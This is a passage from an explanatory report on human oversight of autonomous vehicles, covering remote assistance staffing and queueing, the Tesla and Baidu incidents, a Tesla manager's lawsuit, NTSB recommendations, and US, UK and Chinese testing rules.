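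| Powers | Advise; a US team could also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Advise, change the car's path or nudge it a short way; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Driving licence | Valid local licence and five years' clean record | US licence for at least three years and a clean record |
| Training | Lectures, shadowing, simulations of recorded events and a test for each type of request; recertification every six months | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases and a team leader's approval |
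| Working time | Typical shifts of nine hours | 7.5 hours at the desk, two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch |
| Median delay each way | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | Not disclosed |

Waymo says in its letter that its assistants don't watch vehicles and aren't there to prevent collisions. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool. It also says that its software resolves most requests before anyone replies, and that the 2 mph tool has never been used outside training.

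Tesla's staff also work from a queue of requests. According to Tesla's letter, they can take direct control only after trying everything else, and only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla presents this as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on their replies from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much the vehicles depend on people.

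The number of remote assistants sets only a loose upper limit on how much help they give Waymo's cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the small number as hard evidence that the cars aren't remote-controlled, and 70 people indeed can't drive a fleet of 3,000 cars. But 70 people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, and Waymo's cars drive about four million miles in that time. If the assistants were never idle, they could spend over ten seconds on every mile. The true figure is probably far lower, but the number of assistants alone doesn't prove it.

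May Mobility reported delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds each way, with a worst case of 500. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the centre and 80 to return. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second of delay for an assistant in the Philippines should matter little when that person takes several seconds to answer, provided that the car checks the road again before acting.

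Wrong advice is a more serious concern. All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would reject dangerous guidance, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles, but it is much less able to check a person's answer to a question that its software could not settle with confidence.

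Markey's office objected that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines don't need a US driving licence. Waymo trains them in local road rules, and a US licence wouldn't prove that someone can interpret a confusing scene on a screen. A better check would be to test every assistant on recorded cases that depend on local rules, including cases with school buses.

### Crashes under remote driving

Remote drivers were in control in two of the Austin crashes already mentioned. In July 2025, the car had stopped on the right-hand side of the street and wouldn't move forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left across the street and hit the fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, the monitor had asked for help with navigation. The remote driver continued straight into the barricade at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. Neither car had passengers, according to Tesla's crash reports as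 reproduced by Alvarez (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* and by Engadget.

Both speeds were below Tesla's 10 mph limit. The limit probably kept the damage small, but it didn't prevent the mistakes. Delay could have contributed, because a car at 9 mph moves about two metres in half a second. A poor view could also have contributed, but Tesla's short descriptions don't give a cause.

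A third crash followed in Houston in May 2026, when a remote driver was trying to get a car out of a dead-end road. The car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). By late November, Motorhead had counted five crashes that happened during remote driving and judged Tesla at fault in all of them. In four of the crashes, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the remote driver took over.

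Every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks, because crash reports leave out the times when a remote driver freed a car without trouble. Tesla hasn't published the total number of interventions, so the crash rate can't be calculated. Five crashes in 50 interventions would be alarming, but five in 50,000 might be acceptable at these speeds.

Motorhead also found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, which both say that their staff don't drive the cars remotely. This suggests that robotaxis can operate without remote driving, although passengers may sometimes have to wait for someone to reach a stuck car. The lack of crashes doesn't show that the two companies' staff would be better at driving remotely.

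The safety drivers' repeated corrections in the Las Vegas training programme suggest that remote driving is difficult even when each person drives only one car. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not record in the data fields that a remote operator was driving, so checking its record also requires reading the description of each crash.

### How long a vehicle waits for help

Suppose one assistant looks after 15 vehicles, and each vehicle makes one request an hour that takes two minutes on average. The assistant is busy for 30 minutes in every hour. Because requests arrive at irregular times, half of them will come while the assistant is helping another vehicle.

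In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and the time needed for each one also varies at random. The average wait before the assistant can start is

average wait = average help time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

If requests take an average of two minutes to handle and the operator is busy half the time, the average wait is two minutes. A car at 45 mph would travel about 2.4 km in that time. If every request took exactly two minutes, the average wait would fall to one minute, still far too long to prevent a collision that is seconds away.

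Sharing a larger pool of staff helps a great deal. These figures use the same model and the same demand per vehicle.

| Staff | Vehicles | Staff time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50% | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 25 | 83% | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 30 | 50% | 33% | 40 seconds |
| 10 | 150 | 50% | 4% | About 1 second |

Three of the four rows have the same ratio of 15 vehicles per person, but their average waits range from two minutes to one second. A ratio is therefore of little use without the size of the pool. The average wait also includes requests that are answered immediately. With ten staff, the few requests that have to wait are delayed by an average of 24 seconds, and every assistant still needs time to understand the scene.

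Real demand may also be higher than in this example. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) reports that Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. At an average of 15 mph, that would be three to six requests per vehicle per hour. Cruise's staff answered 98 percent of requests within three seconds. That is quick for a car waiting at a blocked junction, but a car at 45 mph travels 60 metres in that time.

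### When every vehicle needs help at once

Queueing calculations like these assume that each vehicle's problems are independent of the others'. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026).

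During a Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, one passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent and eventually got out alone. Other passengers were stranded in the middle lane of an elevated ring road and were afraid to open the doors into moving traffic. Local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

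Baidu's cars in Wuhan lost contact with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, according to the Chinese news report *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The report also mentions several rear-end collisions. The lost connection is a plausible explanation, but Baidu had still not published the cause when it partly restarted the service, mostly in the suburbs, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026).

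Ten assistants might handle 150 vehicles on an ordinary day, but if 100 vehicles stopped at once and each needed two minutes of help, the assistants would take about 20 minutes to deal with them all. If the data link had failed, they couldn't help any of the vehicles. Other faults can also affect a whole fleet. In December 2025, a power cut put San Francisco's traffic lights out and stopped many Waymo cars.

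Waymo can move work between its four sites, which protects it if one site fails but not if every vehicle needs help at the same moment. Zoox reduces the number of available robotaxis when its staff are overloaded, which helps when demand rises gradually. In a sudden stoppage, vehicles need to be able to leave a fast lane without a connection, and the company needs enough people nearby to reach the ones that can't.

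### How many vehicles can one person oversee?

Robotics researchers have studied a similar question since the early 2000s. They use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can effectively control. In much of the experimental work, one person monitors several drones. In the staffing example, the upper limit would be 30 vehicles, since 30 two-minute requests fill an hour. But the queue would keep growing at that load, so the practical number is much lower.

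Results from supervising drones don't transfer easily to cars. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, point out that a car shares the road with human drivers, so its crashes are more likely to kill someone. An operator also has only a few seconds to help a car joining a motorway, whereas a drone in open sky can often wait.

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) estimated how many remote supervisors it would take to oversee motorway merges. They simulated a day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties, using sensor data from 1 August 2018. An automated car needed a supervisor only if it and a vehicle already on the motorway could both reach the merge point within five seconds. The estimate assumes that a quarter of vehicles are automated and that these don't communicate with one another.

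| County | Peak number with one supervisor per vehicle | Peak number needed for risky merges | Average number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 5,067 | 32 | 8.1 |
| Orange | 3,406 | 24 | 7.2 |
| San Bernardino | 3,400 | 22 | 5.7 |

Remote supervision reduced the number of people needed by more than 99 percent in every county, but most of that reduction comes from assuming that the cars need no supervision between merges. In Los Angeles, supervising every merge, risky or not, would take only 38 people at the peak. The assumption might be reasonable for a finished vehicle, but not for a prototype, which may fail to detect a pedestrian or drift out of its lane anywhere on the route.

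The averages would also be a poor guide to staffing. In the formula that Hickert and colleagues use, the share of merges that find no free supervisor is

P = (aᵏ/k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

where k is the number of supervisors and a is the average number of merges that need one at the same time. If a is 8, then eight supervisors would leave 24 percent of merges unsupervised. Sixteen would leave about 0.5 percent, and 20 about 0.02 percent. Demand can also jump unexpectedly, as it did one afternoon in the simulated Los Angeles traffic. Combining the three counties' teams reduced the number of people needed, particularly when the target for reliability was very high.

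The model leaves out breaks and the time people need between tasks. May Mobility's assistants spend about 84 percent of their working day at their desks, so keeping 32 desks staffed on that pattern would take about 39 people. Switching between tasks could raise that number further. If a merge takes ten seconds to supervise and the supervisor needs another ten to prepare for the next, the average workload doubles.

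Five seconds is also a tight limit. Hickert and colleagues justify it partly by noting that most average takeover times in the simulator research are shorter. But by the rough calculation used earlier for drivers in their own cars, about 6 percent of people would need longer. Cars rarely accelerate as hard as the model allows, which gives supervisors some extra time, though the delay in the data link uses up part of it.

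Workload can be too low as well as too high. As software improves, requests become rarer and assistants sit idle for longer. Idleness matters less for someone who responds to an alert than for someone who has to spot the problem, but a bored or sleepy assistant may still misread the scene. Companies handle this risk differently. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora uses 12-hour day and night shifts with breaks away from the desk. Neither has published evidence on how its schedule affects mistakes.

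### Rules on ratios and qualifications

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Markey planned to introduce a bill covering assistants' locations and qualifications, delays in remote assistance, and reporting. California has its own training requirements, which Zoox says it meets. Nuro adds its California-based assistants to its permits in the state.

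China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a technical supervisor oversees them. According to Aniculaesei and colleagues, the supervisor must monitor the vehicle continuously and be able to stop it or authorise particular manoeuvres.

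A fixed ratio of three vehicles per person is probably too high for someone who has to catch sudden failures on live video, while someone who answers occasional questions may be able to supervise far more. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, deals more directly with what went wrong in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网科技, it requires the vehicle to cope by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

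## Oversight by companies, regulators and courts

A company can have good rules for its crews, cameras and remote staff and still break them regularly, so someone has to check that it follows them. That person needs enough time for the job and the authority to stop the cars.

### Checks inside the company

The person who audits operators shouldn't also have to meet a mileage target, because an honest audit will sometimes reduce the miles driven. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's head of operations handled both testing and its safety. It would be better for shift managers to review footage and ride along with crews, and for a safety manager outside operations to check a sample of their reviews.

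Any operator should be able to end a drive without asking permission. A shift manager should be able to close a route, and the safety manager should be able to ground the fleet. Companies can set some of the triggers for these decisions in advance, much as airlines set the height at which pilots must abandon a bad landing. For example, a company could stop testing a software version after operators catch two failures too late, and restart only when the safety manager agrees. Without preset triggers, someone has to argue for stopping each time, usually with a colleague who is under deadline pressure.

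A weekly review can look for gradual changes that no single drive would reveal.

| Weekly figure | Drift it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of random clips in which the operator looks away too long | Operators are coming to trust the car too much |
| The slowest tenth of responses to failures | Operators are waiting longer for the car to act |
| Breaks taken, compared with breaks scheduled | Crews are skipping rest to finish routes |
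| Clip reviews and ride-alongs completed, compared with the plan | Managers can't keep up |
| Shifts run with fewer operators or managers than planned | Understaffing is becoming normal |

Small samples can show declining attention across a fleet long before they show it in one operator. Suppose reviewers watch ten random clips a week from each of 38 operators. If operators look away too long in 2 percent of clips, reviewers will find about eight cases a week. If the share rises to 5 percent, they will find about 19, an increase too large to put down to chance. For a single operator, the same change means going from one bad clip every five weeks to one every two, which could take months to notice.

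### One manager for 38 operators

A lawsuit alleges that Tesla overloaded the person responsible for this checking. Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's self-driving tests in Houston, filed the suit himself in a federal court there on 27 July 2026, according to Independent en Español's *Probadores de autos autónomos de Tesla habrían estado tan saturados*. He says Tesla fired him for raising safety concerns. His claims are unproven, and Tesla did not respond to requests for comment from The Independent or Electrek.

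Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* reports that Medrano had to audit driving clips, ride along with operators every week and manage safety incidents. He alleges that Tesla increased his team from 15 operators to 38, working three shifts around the clock, and left him as the only manager. The complaint calls this a breach of a mandatory baseline of 15 operators per manager, and cites a May 2024 message in which the director of the Autopilot department told managers he wanted around one lead for every 15 drivers. That could have been a staffing target rather than a safety limit, which may matter in court. An assessor would want an explanation either way, because Tesla allegedly chose a ratio and then let it more than double.

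A rough calculation makes the complaint plausible. If a manager spent an hour a week riding with each operator and ten minutes watching that person's clips, 15 operators would take 17.5 hours and 38 would take more than 44, before any incidents or paperwork. Because the cars run in three shifts, even a manager who works 80 of the week's 168 hours is also off duty for more than half the time they are out, and that would be true with only 15 operators.

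According to The Independent, Medrano himself had to work 60 to 80 hours a week and stay on call at weekends. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* attributes those hours to the test drivers, which would be a more direct danger on the road.

According to the complaint, Medrano told the director in February 2025 that safety supervision was failing, and received a warning about his performance rating in reply. In late March he asked for at least a week off and called the request his distress signal. Days later, at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March, an operator phoned him after another vehicle sideswiped the test car (Kenney, 2026, *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*). Medrano says he took the call in his sleep, laughed, gave unsafe instructions and remembered nothing afterwards. The operator stayed at the scene for an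 hour, and an allegedly drunk stranger approached her there.

If the account is accurate, the emergency procedure for a fleet running all night depended on one exhausted person waking up properly. None of this shows that understaffing caused the collision.

Tesla fired Medrano on 1 May 2025, and the director blamed him for not delegating, according to the complaint. The complaint also says that Tesla promoted one of his subordinates to replace him and flew in two team leaders from Dallas to help. The extra help suggests Tesla came to think one manager wasn't enough, although a newly promoted manager might have needed temporary help anyway.

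News reports disagree about whether the suit also alleges that Tesla trains operators to intervene at the last possible moment so that it can collect more data. SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* says the suit does, while Independent en Español attributes the claim to earlier reporting by Business Insider. Anyone with access to Tesla's training materials and braking records could check the claim. Such a policy would be more dangerous than a shortage of managers, because it would deliberately use up the few seconds operators have to intervene.

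SlashGear reports that the court set the first pre-trial conference for 19 November 2026. Such a conference normally settles the timetable and doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB wanted governments to examine a company's safety arrangements before its cars reached the road. The NTSB can't order anyone to act, so it made six recommendations.

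| Addressed to | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment report before testing | NHTSA declined in 2020; still open |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the reports, including how companies monitor operators | NHTSA declined in 2020; still open |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators | The NTSB gives no closing date |
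| Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | The NTSB gives no closing date |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Encourage other states to do both | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish its safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought the group |

The closing dates come from the NTSB's summary of its investigations. In a letter to the federal truck safety regulator, the NTSB (2023) rated NHTSA's response to both recommendations unacceptable. NHTSA's list, whose newest entry dates from January 2024, shows both as open.

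The NTSB was satisfied with the association of motor vehicle administrators, but the association only had to encourage states to adopt such requirements. The NTSB still reports in its summary that many states lack them.

NHTSA (2020) explained its refusal in a letter to the NTSB. NHTSA knew of no agreement among developers on how to judge the safety of such information, and it thought voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and in the meantime encouraged companies to publish reports on 12 subjects, such as cybersecurity and crashworthiness. None of the 12 is about the person supervising a test.

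The lack of agreement was a good reason not to set a pass mark for driving software, but regulators could still have asked whether a company had a camera facing the operator and somebody to review the recordings. The NTSB says that NHTSA doesn't evaluate the voluntary reports and that many contain no meaningful safety information.

Federal policy may be moving towards one of the NTSB's aims. In a July 2026 letter, the US transport secretary asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The letter also asked for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, so a federal requirement might come with the loss of stricter rules in states like California. NHTSA is updating its guidance for the first time since 2017, and has asked for comments on safety management systems and remote assistance. Its formal proposal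 for automated vehicles, issued in October 2026, concerned lights and controls, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

### What governments require

At the federal level, US companies mainly have to report crashes. Under the current order, a company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone dies or goes to hospital, the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. The latest version narrowed the range of less serious crashes that companies must report and dropped follow-up reports for serious ones, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA still requires monthly reports of other crashes involving automated driving systems.

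A company can report a crash only if it knows about it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it. A test company with a crew on board has less excuse for not knowing. But NHTSA would never have learned from crash reports about the 18 Uber operators who broke the phone policy.

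California requires companies to get permission before they run a commercial service with automated vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and some provisions took effect later in the year. Before it can apply, a company has to test with a safety driver, then without one. Each stage requires a safety case and a minimum mileage, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. Cars and other light vehicles need 50,000 miles per stage. Heavy trucks, which the old rules banned, need 500,000 miles before commercial use, including 100,000 in California.

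These mileages give a company experience, but they are weak evidence of safety. Driving 50,000 miles without a dangerous failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that such failures happen less than once per 17,000 miles. A crash-free record in the first stage shows even less about the software, because the safety driver may have prevented crashes.

California also has new ways to enforce its rules once testing starts. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes a driverless car that made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno, who couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice, and it must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also demand information or restrict part of a company's operation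 without cancelling its permit.

Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to get permits to test heavy autonomous trucks in California, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over the new rules in August 2026.

California has long required companies to give the DMV an outline of their training for safety operators and to certify that each operator has completed it. Operators must also have a clean recent driving record, keep watch, and be able to take over.

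Arizona requires much less. A 2021 law lets a company test automated vehicles with a licensed person aboard who can take over. The company must send the state a written certification and a plan for dealing with police only before running vehicles without a driver.

The UK doesn't require a permit for a trial with a safety driver if the vehicle is roadworthy, insured and driven within the law. Under the trialling code, organisations should prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version. The code isn't law, but according to early editions, ignoring it could count against a company in court.

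The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires finished vehicles to be authorised in advance. To qualify, a vehicle must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. The company behind an authorised vehicle is responsible for how it drives itself, and can commit a crime by hiding safety information from the regulator. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself. A safety operator in a prototype doesn't get this protection and is still legally the driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

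Under China's national testing rules, issued in 2021, an outside body tests the vehicle on a closed site before local authorities allow it on public roads. Operators need at least three years' driving experience, a clean record and training by the company. The vehicle must keep data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure, including video of the operator, so investigators can see whether that person was watching.

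### Do the rules test supervision?

Most of these rules require a qualified person with some training to be present, but they don't require evidence that operators catch failures in the vehicle under test. California's and the UK's safety cases could include such evidence, but in the UK a trial with a safety driver can begin without a regulator approving the safety case. China's video requirement helps after a crash, but recordings don't help prevent crashes if the company rarely reviews them, as happened at Uber.

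In its letter, the NTSB criticises the same weakness in US policy on lorries. The lorry regulator had seen no need to change its rules for partly automated lorries, since a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel. The NTSB replied that neither research nor its own investigations support the assumption that the driver will stay alert and take over in time. It also asked the regulator to examine whether the limits on lorry drivers' hours suit drivers who are only monitoring.

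Requiring an attendant to pay attention may not be enough if the vehicle doesn't give them a way to intervene. After a minor shuttle crash in Las Vegas, the NTSB found that the attendant was paying attention but had no adequate way to take control, because the shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals.

A regulator could use permits to test supervision more directly. It could ask for the results of staged failures on a closed course, run with the same controls and software the company plans to use on the road. It could also pick random dates and ask for the footage from those shifts. Neither check would require the regulator to understand the driving software.

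### Approval first or reports afterwards

The main argument for requiring approval before testing is that the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to take part. By the time a crash is reported, someone may already be hurt, and serious crashes are too rare to give early warning of poor supervision. A reviewer who could refuse a permit might have asked Uber why it was removing the second crew member. Jennifer Homendy, then an NTSB board member, blamed both the federal government and Arizona for failing to regulate testing, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

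Approval has drawbacks, however. A regulator may not have the staff to judge a complicated system, and its decision can go out of date with the next software release. Companies can also go elsewhere. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit, and Uber moved them to Arizona. FreightWaves reports that at least 26 states have less prescriptive rules than California, so strict approval in one state may partly move the danger to another.

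A permit gives the state a quick way to stop a company, though it doesn't guarantee safety. Cruise had California permits in October 2023 when one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles, partly on the grounds that the company had initially withheld video of the dragging. Cruise disputed that claim. Oversight based only on company reports would have depended much more on Cruise's honesty.

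The strongest case is for the regulator to approve a company's supervision plan and leave individual software releases to the company, within limits. The plan would cover crew size, shift length, attention checks and the power to stop testing, which change less often than software. The company would need fresh approval before weakening any of these or moving to faster roads. It would report late interventions as well as crashes, and the regulator would check some of the original recordings, because a company that undercounted these events could otherwise look safe.

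Federal regulators can already approve some finished vehicles in stages. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxis from parts of eight vehicle safety standards, on condition that the agency can issue operating authorisations and widen them as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

### Who takes the blame

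After the Tempe crash, only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, without giving detailed reasons. By then Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family.

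*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the official account stressed operators' mistakes although a misleading control panel had made the situation hard to understand.

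Much of Elish's argument fits the Tempe crash, because Vasquez had no control over Uber's decisions about crewing, emergency braking and oversight. But she knew that her job was to watch the road, and she breached that duty by choosing to stream a show on her phone during the drive, however badly Uber managed the risk. The argument is much stronger for an operator whose mind drifts after hours of watching, or one who looks at the hazard and waits half a second too long because the car usually brakes.

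The operator's breach of duty doesn't excuse the company, since both can be responsible for the same death. If another careful operator would probably have failed in the same conditions, most of the responsibility lies with whoever set those conditions. If the operator chose to stop watching, the operator is at fault, and so is a company that knew operators were doing this and hardly checked.

Convicting a company is harder because its decisions are spread among many people, and prosecutors usually need a specific duty that it broke. The car-parts maker Ajin pleaded guilty after Regina Elsea's death because federal law already required lockout and made it a crime to wilfully violate that requirement and cause a worker's death. No equivalent federal rule specified how Uber had to supervise its operators. Clear duties for test companies would therefore help prevent accidents and make it easier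 to hold a company responsible when it ignores them.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should choose the dates and ask for the original records from those days, because a company's summary can make a bad month look good. Comparing records can also reveal errors, such as a rota that shows a break at 11 a.m. when the vehicle's log shows it was driving.

| Document or record | Failure it would reveal |
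|---|---|
| Staged-failure results for the current software, including the slowest responses | Operators can't catch the vehicle's failures in time |
| Test reports for the brake, steering and stop controls | An attentive operator can't actually take over |
| Footage from random shifts, with the company's own reviews of it | Operators look away and nobody notices |
| Rotas for operators and managers, with vehicle logs and on-call records | Crews skip breaks, or one tired manager covers every shift |
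| Training materials, intervention rules and bonus criteria | The company teaches or pays operators to intervene late |
| Risk assessments for changes to software, crew size or emergency braking | The company removes a safeguard without replacing it |
| Every decision to stop or restart testing, with names and reasons | Nobody uses the authority to stop, or production managers overrule it |
| Internal incident records, alongside the reports sent to regulators | The company leaves out or plays down crashes |
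| Staff safety complaints and what managers did about them | Warnings reach managers and nothing changes |
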